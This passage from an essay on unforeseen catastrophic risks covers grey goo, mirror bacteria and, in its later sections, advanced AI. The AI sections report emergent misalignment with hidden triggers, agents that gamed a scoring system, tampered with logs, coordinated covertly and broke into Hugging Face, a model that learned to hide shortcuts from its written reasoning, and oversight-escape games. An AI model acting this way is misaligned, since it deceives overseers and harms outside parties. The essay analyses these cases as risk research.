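doublings. A typical bacterium weighs about $10^{-15}$ kilograms, and the fastest species divide every 15 to 20 minutes. The Earth weighs about $6\times10^{24}$ kilograms, so one bacterium's descendants would outweigh it after 133 doublings, which would take less than two days. Bacteria never come close, because they run out of food and other organisms kill them.

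The same calculation gives an alarming answer for every replicator, even harmless ones, so it cannot show which are dangerous. The danger depends on how much a replicator can consume and whether anything can stop it while it is still rare. Replicators also give off heat as they work, and this may limit very fast machines more than anything else does.

### Drexler's warning

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made the danger famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which also promoted the technology. He imagined an "assembler", a machine smaller than a living cell that would build things by putting groups of atoms in place one by one. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his calculation that a replicator of a billion atoms, handling a million atoms per second, would copy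 itself in 1,000 seconds. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, there would be about $2^{36}$ of them, or more than 68 billion.

Drexler warned that self-replicating machines able to feed on almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." He thought they could easily be too tough and small to stop unless people had prepared for them.

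Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tested this warning with numbers. He first asked what the machines could eat. Rock contains too little energy to power them, so the main target would be living matter, which supplies both carbon and fuel. Freitas estimated that the Earth has about $5\times10^{15}$ kilograms of it, of which 23 per cent is carbon. Machines made mostly of carbon could therefore turn it into at most about $1.2\times10^{15}$ kilograms of themselves. He put the smallest plausible machine at $1.7\times10^{-18}$ kilograms, which gives

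$$\log_2\frac{1.2\times10^{15}}{1.7\times10^{-18}}\approx109\ \text{doublings}$$

At 100 seconds per copy, the descendants of a single machine would need about three hours. (Freitas's own figure is about two hours, because he let each new part start work before the rest of its machine was ready.)

### Why heat sets the limit

The machines could not keep up this pace because they would produce too much heat. The last doubling produces half of the final mass, and Freitas expected early designs to release about 100 million joules of waste heat per kilogram. If that doubling took 100 seconds, it would release heat thousands of times faster than the Earth receives it from sunlight, and the machines would boil or burn their food before they could consume it. To limit warming to about 4°C, which Freitas took as roughly the threshold for prompt detection, the last doubling would have to take about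 20 months. Faster replication would warm the Earth more and be easier to notice.

Freitas seems to have given the defenders too much time. His 20 months assumes about $5\times10^{23}$ joules of heat, five times his own figure for the chemical energy in the whole biosphere. If we count only the machines built in the last doubling, the heat is nearer $6\times10^{22}$ joules, and at the same level of warming they could finish in about two months. Drexler thought that more efficient machines might in theory release a thousandth of the waste heat Freitas assumed. The last doubling could then take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the environment, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

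Some other limits matter more for an accident than for an attack. Machines drifting on the wind from a single laboratory would need about a month to spread around the globe, but someone who released them at ten thousand sites could cut this to six hours. The machines might also run short of sulphur, which could slow their copying by a factor of up to 41. Freitas and Merkle add that endless doubling assumes the machines never wear out, but real ones would.

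Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would reveal an outbreak early. Someone would still have to destroy the machines, and he expected this to require nanotechnology as advanced as the replicators. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, objected in *Wired* in 2000 that such a defence might itself attack the biosphere, and he wanted scientists to give up the technology. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle reply that a ban would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups developing defences.

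### Factories without free-living replicators

Freitas thought that machines able to eat the biosphere would be so hard to design that they were very unlikely to arise by accident. Chris Phoenix and Drexler went further, arguing in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004) that manufacturers have no need for free-living replicators. A factory could contain vast numbers of tiny machines, all fixed in place, and make the parts for a second factory. Production could still grow exponentially, but the machines could not feed on natural materials or evolve.

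Drexler did not retract the claim that grey goo was physically possible. He and Phoenix wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator, because someone might build one deliberately. But they thought building one would be difficult and rather pointless, and they worried more about ordinary weapons made with the new technology. The remaining risk was mostly what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a malicious risk. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered public debate and distracted people from problems such as strategic competition.

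Many scientists doubted that anyone could build molecular assemblers. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where atoms react, and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that the enzymes and ribosomes in living cells handle molecules without such fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo expected software to handle the design's complexity, but suspected that a small self-replicator made of diamond-like materials might be impossible because such materials allow so few designs.

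Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology in 2004 and found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They thought regulators had more immediate concerns, such as the toxicity of loose nanoparticles. Their judgement was mainly about timing, so it was a good reason to work on other problems first, but it did not show that the machines would never exist.

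Nobody is known to have built the factories that Phoenix and Drexler described, either. Researchers now call the idea atomically precise manufacturing. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), a funder of research on global risks, describe it as using arrays of nanoscale devices to guide reactive molecules. Scientists have been able to position individual atoms with special microscopes since 1989, but this is far from building a machine that can make a wide range of products or copy itself.

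In *Evaluating future nanotechnology* (2018), Steven Umbrello and Seth Baum asked what would follow if the technology did work. They expected it to make people richer and help the environment, but also to make violence by small groups easier. They leaned towards expecting a net benefit, but had too little data for a firm conclusion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) still lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that could arrive if AI greatly accelerates research. It also predicts less acceleration in fields that depend on slow experiments, and building with single atoms may be one of them.

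### Why natural defences might miss mirror life

Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same parts connected in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror organism, all of these would have the opposite handedness.

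*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on mirror bacteria. In isolation, and with suitable nutrients, such a bacterium should behave exactly like its natural twin. Evolution could not produce it from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. So although mirror bacteria, like ultracold atoms, do not occur in nature, their absence is no evidence that they would fail to thrive.

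Molecules often recognise each other by fitting together, so a mirror bacterium's molecules may not fit those of other organisms, just as a right-handed glove does not fit a left hand. An animal's first line of defence relies on receptors that detect common features of bacteria, and most of these receptors depend on handedness. If they miss a mirror bacterium, they may never activate the rest of the immune system.

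Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps. Before the body makes antibodies, immune cells must detect and seize the invader, then cut up its proteins and display the pieces. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

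Bacteria regularly leak into the body through small injuries in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system usually clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would instead multiply, perhaps fatally. These bacteria might not need to be specially adapted to their host, so they could infect an unusually wide range of species.

Outside the body, viruses called phages kill many bacteria. A phage reproduces by making a bacterium copy its genes, and a mirror bacterium's machinery could not read those genes. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), called resistance to normal phages "absolutely 100 percent sure". Adamala and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume mirror bacteria. They cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction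 of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not estimate how likely this is.

### How the would-be builders changed their minds

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia for four days to propose adventurous projects for the US National Science Foundation. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror bacteria were one of the group's favourite ideas. The group hoped to learn about the origin of life and to use the bacteria to make drugs that the immune system would not attack. The foundation supported early work, and Chinese and German agencies also funded research in mirror biology.

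After a team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University briefly warned that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life if they escaped from a laboratory. Other scientists did not pursue the warning because such organisms seemed a distant prospect. By 2019 the technology had advanced, but neither chemists nor biologists knew how far the other group had got. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who attended the meeting, recalled, "There was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room."

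If the later fears are right, the researchers at that meeting faced something very close to an unseen risk. The warning was in print, but the people planning the work were largely unaware of it. The danger also resembled Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report published with the 2024 warning concludes that well-intentioned research would probably have led to mirror life eventually if nobody had raised serious concerns.

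People outside the field raised the question again. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and a staff member suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 the organization began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to investigate biological dangers including this one. Esvelt grew worried, and over dinner in February 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake in his reasoning. Relman could not find one, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he asked.

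Relman, Szostak and a larger group then looked for a convincing argument that mirror life would be safe. One member was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had shared the foundation's 2019 grant. In late 2023 and early 2024, the group asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Adamala came to believe the danger was real, and told Ornes she was embarrassed that she had not raised it herself. Glass said he started to feel ill as he realised where 20 years of his own work might lead.

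In December 2024, *Science* published a warning about mirror bacteria by 38 authors, with a 299-page technical report. Most of the authors had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and some had long-term goals of creating them. The warning is more credible given that some argued against their own ambitions. But the authors worked on one analysis together and may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 38 separate judgements would be.

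### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that mirror bacteria could compete with ordinary ones. Many nutrients are handed, and a mirror bacterium would struggle to use them. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said that such bacteria would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage". Adamala and colleagues reply that nutrients without handedness are common enough for bacteria to grow in many natural environments, including inside animals. Mirror bacteria might also make up for a poorer diet by escaping viruses and predators. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

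The effects inside the body are similarly uncertain. In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser held a roundtable with experts, two of whom had signed the warning. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), which gives their conclusions, says that reversed molecules might stop a bacterium from causing disease in its usual ways, for example by invading cells. The experts did not know whether this would outweigh the advantage of evading the immune system. But bacteria can do harm without invading cells. Like a tumour, they could take up oxygen, nutrients and space, and the experts thought that even a little growth might do damage.

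Other scientists point out that sugars called glycans already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, some of them on pathogens, and that the immune system can recognise both. This is evidence that immunity does not depend entirely on handedness, but it does not show that the immune system would respond strongly enough to a fully mirror-image organism.

Medicine would offer some protection against mirror bacteria. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), a few existing antibiotics should work because they have no handedness or contain both forms, and researchers could probably develop new drugs and vaccines. But supplying these to everyone in time would be very hard, and nobody could treat every wild plant, animal and patch of soil.

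Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, objects mainly that the warnings are premature. He told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and he has urged colleagues not to base decisions on speculation. Ellington told Ornes that if something is going to harm humanity, mirror life is "about position 382 on my list". The two sides' forecasts are fairly close. Adamala and colleagues put mirror life at least a decade away, and the British roundtable leaned towards decades while allowing for a sudden breakthrough. They disagree more about whether such a distant danger justifies limits now.

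In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect few reliable early warning signs and fear that containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They take the expert assessment of the danger from mirror life as their starting point, and WHO also relies heavily on the article in *Science*. Their agreement shows that the warning has persuaded serious institutions, but it does little to confirm the biology.

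Neither side can settle the matter by building a mirror bacterium, because that experiment is banned. Esvelt complains that nobody has seriously challenged the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything, but the ban makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Researchers can still reduce the uncertainty by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which does not require a living organism. Adamala and colleagues suggest such work, and some of their critics want it too.

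The case against creating mirror bacteria holds even if disaster is unlikely, because the expected benefits are small. WHO sees few benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity, since chemists could make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. The British experts were less confident about this, noting that chemists cannot yet produce some promising molecules in large quantities. Producing them at that scale is one of the main reasons for wanting a mirror organism.

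### Where to draw the line

Adamala and colleagues proposed that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Safeguards might fail through evolution or human error, and others could copy the methods but omit the safeguards. The researchers also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring sales of some materials. They recommended no new restrictions on the mirror molecules that chemists make for drugs and research.

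Several groups adopted similar positions in 2025. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at the Spirit of Asilomar biotechnology conference signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American funder, said it would not pay for work leading to a mirror microbe.

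In September 2025, scientists discussed the subject in Manchester and at a workshop of the US National Academies. The workshop's proceedings, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), list participants' technical questions, including which tools could detect mirror molecules or cells. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a brief in March 2026 that calls for international limits well before mirror life becomes possible. In July, Kalra and colleagues advised the United States to start with China, to share its research openly, and to promise never to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, describes another international conference, in Singapore that September.

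Nearly everyone in this debate would permit useful mirror molecules, and hardly anyone now argues for building a mirror organism. They disagree about the steps in between. Adamala and others would stop before mirror ribosomes, the machinery cells use to make proteins, because they think the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing because they might make medicines more efficiently, and he thinks they are still far from a living cell. The British roundtable opposed a ban on all research labelled mirror life because it thought a ban would deprive the country of useful products and of the knowledge it needs to manage the risk.

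### Two warnings compared

Drexler warned about grey goo when nobody knew how to build the machines, and 40 years later nobody has built them. He later withdrew his assumption that manufacturers would want free-living replicators, which had made an accident seem likely. The first warning about mirror life also came early but had almost no effect. The second came after agencies had begun to fund relevant work, and it persuaded several of the people most able to continue that work.

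The central issue in both debates was how to separate a useful product from the thing that copies itself. Phoenix and Drexler wanted fixed factories, and Adamala and colleagues want chemists to make mirror molecules without an organism. The separation is more complete for nanotechnology, at least in theory, because a fixed factory would be as productive as free-living machines, while an organism might still turn out to be the cheapest way to make some mirror molecules.

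There are also biological reasons to take mirror life more seriously. Ordinary bacteria prove that free-living replicators of that size can exist, whereas nobody knows whether a diamond-like machine could copy itself in the wild. Freitas's machines would be detectable by their heat if they worked fast, but mirror bacteria should be no hotter than their natural counterparts. They might also be harder to find than ordinary bacteria. The British experts warned that current disease monitoring would miss them because it recognises only molecules of natural handedness.

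Both dangers were identified outside routine safety reviews. Drexler thought of grey goo while working out what his own machines could do. Mirror life was examined thoroughly only after a funder searched for catastrophic risks and sent someone to consult immunologists. That search was an informal kind of horizon scanning.

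## Is advanced AI still an unseen risk?

One example that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues gave in 2020 is an AI system that learns much faster than its makers expected, becomes a powerful agent, and kills people so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. They called this an unseen risk to the extent that nobody then knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. By late 2026, leading developers were openly warning of the danger, and AI agents had broken into the computers of outside companies. Developers now know about the general danger, but they still cannot reliably predict what a new system will do.

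### What the 2020 example assumed

The risk in the example is unseen rather than malicious, because risks are classed by what people know and want, and the people who trained the system neither foresaw the deaths nor wanted them. The agent's own intent to kill matters later, when it affects whether anyone survives. Most disasters would miss some people by luck, such as those in isolated communities, but an agent that wants no survivors can search for those people and anticipate their plans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an "agency risk". They also supposed that a single improvement to an algorithm might be enough to make a system dangerous, which would leave few chances to respond.

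The idea predated 2020. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cited Bostrom, who had published a book about it in 2014, and a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro on why an agent might act first to prevent interference. Scholars had described the outcome, but the risk still counted as unseen because nobody could say what kind of system would produce it.

### Warnings and doubts

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Training rewards models for high scores, and Christiano fears that they are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said at the same event that nobody knows how to control superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost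 everything).

Senior people at AI companies have voiced similar concerns. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

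Other experts disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, considers any figure a wild guess and thinks such a disaster "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that before anyone trusted a system with important decisions, it would have to prove itself in less critical work, where one that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail first. Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

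The 2020 scheme classifies a danger by what the people doing the work know about it, so the same kind of system could fall into different classes at two companies. The danger would be an accident risk at a developer that publishes warnings about it, isolates its systems and monitors them, but an unseen risk at a developer that had dismissed it in good faith.

The general danger of advanced AI may have become an accident risk, while particular behaviours stay unseen until somebody trains a system that shows them. This would reconcile the warnings with the surprises. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described something like this when he told Axios that models are becoming superhuman in many ways and "we are just sailing in unknown waters." Three cases from 2025 and 2026 help to test the claim.

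### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrow task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with security flaws, without any warning. When the researchers asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

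The model's broader harmful behavior seems to have depended on the apparent purpose of the flawed code. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not become broadly harmful. In another version, the model gave harmful answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so someone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

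Betley and colleagues found this effect by accident during earlier work. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) mentions that experts surveyed before the results were published found them highly unexpected. The survey's timing makes it unusually good evidence of surprise, because people often decide after the event that they had seen it coming. Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. Their models gave harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and even a very small model showed the effect.

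Researchers have since learned a good deal about the cause. A team at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity, associated with a "toxic persona", that grew stronger in the affected models. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before the narrow training, and found that they could use this to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also tried several training schedules, but found none that clearly taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere.

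So the behaviour was unseen when Betley and colleagues first trained the model, but within months other researchers could look for it. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that developers might eventually predict some of these effects before training. However, they could predict only effects that somebody had already discovered, and the next unexpected effect may be of a different kind.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

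In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a computer.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had put them in separate environments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of Greenblatt and two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI.

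Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They spent the next several days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a largely Spanish-language account of METR's findings, says that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join.

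Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a further incident. On 19 July, five agents used the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot".

The three investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. They could examine what the agents wrote to each other and to themselves, which is good evidence of how the agents cooperated but weaker evidence of their motives, since a model's written reasoning may be incomplete.

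Researchers had known for years that a system rewarded for a score may find a way to get the score without doing the task. Christiano's warning is about the same problem in more capable systems. OpenAI had also isolated the agents, which suggests it had foreseen some danger. In these respects the break-in was an accident. But OpenAI does not seem to have expected hundreds of isolated agents to find each other, divide up the work and attack an outside company together, and that part is closer to an unseen risk.

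The break-in also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They are right that a test exposed the problem before anyone gave these agents an important job, but the test itself gave the agents a chance to do harm because their isolation failed.

### A penalty that hid the problem

Google's case involved a danger that researchers had already demonstrated. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to check for misbehaviour. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Several developers therefore try not to penalise models for what they write in their reasoning.

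Google does not penalise it deliberately either, but in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, it described a training run where this happened by mistake. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, which could have looked like success, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

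This was a pure accident risk on a small scale. The developers knew the mechanism and had a policy against it, and the mistake happened anyway. It disproves the simple version of the claim, because this behaviour was foreseen before the system was trained. The claim is right about emergent misalignment and partly right about the break-in. Developers therefore have to guard against known failures that return through carelessness and against ones nobody has imagined, and a list of known dangers helps only with the known failures.

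### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, the physicist who earlier criticised the safety review of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider with Bostrom, wants AI companies to calculate the danger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with three colleagues at MIT, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. The name comes from the story of Compton's estimate of the risk of atmospheric ignition, although the paper's figure for that estimate is ten times the one in Buck's article.

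Engels and colleagues point out that regulators set numerical limits on the risk from other dangerous technologies. For example, American rules require the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. To get a comparable number for AI, they studied a plan in which people use a weaker system, which they trust, to supervise a stronger one, which they do not. If this works, they trust the stronger system and use it to supervise an even stronger one.

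They treated each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to escape its supervision. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure that chess players use. If the overseer is rated $E_G$ at the game and the opponent $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 1 game in 11. The plan works only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply. Five steps with a 90 per cent chance of success each give a 59 per cent chance overall. But smaller steps leave a smaller gap between the two players, so a long chain can still be better than one large step. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game.

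They had language models play four games against each other and measured how the players' ratings at each game changed with their general ability. From this they estimated the chance of successfully supervising a system with a general rating 400 points higher:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with others which player is a secret enemy | 13.5% |
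| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The chance falls further for stronger systems. Debate gave the most encouraging result, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters got no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, greater general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. More capable attackers were more likely to write a flawed program that still worked, but they were no better at hiding the flaws.

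These results do not establish a probability of losing control. Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive, whereas a real system that had learned deception during training might be better or worse at it. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers barely won half their games against the weakest overseers, so the figure of 10 per cent seems to come from extending the trend to stronger systems that nobody tested. Wargames most resembles a real escape, but another language model made up the story and decided whether the AI got out. In an early version of the paper, Engels and colleagues warned that it would be premature to draw a conclusion from the high escape rates.

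### What the 90 per cent depends on

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90 per cent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The newspaper did not explain how he reached this figure. The figure is close to the overseer's failure rates in three of the four games (86.5 to 90.6 per cent), but in the fourth, Debate, the overseer fails 48 per cent of the time.

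The games imply a 90 per cent chance of disaster only if real supervision resembles the harder games, the gap in ability is at least 400 points, a single failure means permanent loss of control, and people build such a system without finding a better method first. In September 2026 Tegmark told CBS News that the probability of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%" if people allowed a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow down could accept that conditional estimate and still give a much lower overall figure.

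Other people's estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Those listed by Axios range from 10 to 25 per cent, given by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, to 99.99 per cent, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these estimates cover only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that people survive. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century. The median answer was 5 per cent and the average was 14.4 per cent. Hinton puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling."

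Engels and colleagues add that the danger depends on how often people take the risk. If each attempt to supervise a stronger system fails with probability *p*, and attempts follow each other at intervals of *τ*, the chance of still being in control after time *t* is

$$P(t)=(1-p)^{t/\tau}$$

The paper's formula has the wrong sign in the exponent, which would make control more likely over time. If each attempt carried a 10 per cent risk of losing control and there was one attempt a year, the chance of keeping control would fall below half in less than seven years. A company that calculated a low risk for its next system would therefore also need to consider how many more systems would follow.

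### Why AI has no radiation-loss calculation

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also had to judge a danger they could not safely test. But they were studying a single process, and they could use physics to set an upper limit on the energy gained and compare it with the energy lost to radiation.

No known law sets a comparable limit on how harmful an AI model can become after a given kind of training, and emergent misalignment shows that small changes in the training examples can greatly alter the result. There is also no known quantity that, like radiation, grows with the danger and is certain to stop it. Human supervision is the nearest equivalent, but a capable system might learn to evade it. Measurements of nitrogen stay valid because nitrogen does not change, but measurements of one AI model may not apply to the next. AI researchers also cannot look to nature for reassurance, as physicists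 do with cosmic rays.

The Compton constant is therefore an estimate, not an upper limit. To calculate it for a real company, researchers would need to know how well its supervision methods work as models improve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading company using, outside research, the methods designed for supervising more capable systems. Other researchers have outlined how a developer might argue that its safeguards would hold even against a model that tried to defeat them, but by October 2026 nobody had demonstrated such an argument for a powerful system.

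A model that cannot plan for long enough, or hide its actions well enough, cannot take control, whatever goals it has learned. This is a useful argument for present systems, and it resembles the point that a bomb could not heat enough air to start a fire. The International AI Safety Report relied on limits of this kind. The argument is sound while those limits last, but companies are working to make their systems more capable, whereas a fission bomb's fuel fixed the energy it could release. Someone has to check the argument again for every new model. The check relies on test scores, and a low score would prove little if the model could do badly on purpose.

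### From small failures to a catastrophe

Tegmark told Democracy Now! in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that AI agents had broken into four outside organisations and stolen data from Hugging Face. He said the Hugging Face break-in had caused no enormous harm, and called it a "canary in the coal mine". As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get a better score, and nothing suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone.

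An AI agent with a harmless aim could still be dangerous. The agent in the 2020 example kills people because they might get in the way of some other objective, not out of malice. The July agents did nothing so extreme, but they broke into other people's systems and tried to alter records for the sake of a score. Axios lists abilities that AI would need to improve greatly before it could cause a catastrophe, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems. The July agents showed early forms of all four at one of the world's leading AI companies, during a test that its staff had designed.

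We cannot infer the likelihood of a catastrophe from the incidents. *Is This the Singularity?*, an online essay, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. We cannot turn that number into a rate without knowing how many tasks the models carried out, or how serious most of the incidents were. Even an accurate rate of small failures would not give the probability of a large one, since a catastrophe also requires abilities that present systems lack. So LeCun could accept every fact about the break-in and still consider extinction very unlikely.

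Frequent small failures also have an advantage, because AI developers can study a failed test and improve the next system. A collider's first harmful event might have left no chance to do that. Developers can learn this way only while failures remain small and visible. After Google's mistaken penalty, the model mentioned fewer shortcuts in its reasoning, and anyone counting only those mentions would have thought the problem was getting better.

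## How likely is a danger that nobody has thought of?

Nobody can calculate the risk from a danger that nobody has described, so researchers have either tried to infer it from how long humanity has survived or given their best guess. A safe record is weaker evidence than people tend to expect. Even after 1,000 safe inventions, the next could carry a risk of up to about 0.3 per cent, and that limit assumes that the next invention resembles the earlier ones.

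### Balls in an urn

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and the rest are shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent anything. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom thinks this is due to luck rather than careful policy.

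Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

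Unlike that black ball, which does its damage through malice, a Type-0 vulnerability does it by accident. Bostrom's imagined example is "Castle Bravissimo". In it, a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, and physicists overlook this as easily as they overlooked the reaction of lithium-7 before the Castle Bravo test. The first atomic bomb then ends life on Earth in 1945. Bostrom thinks we may have been lucky that the mistake was in the Bravo calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere. But luck is not the whole explanation, because the ignition calculation was deliberately pessimistic, unlike the Bravo one.

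Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't.

### What a run of safe draws shows

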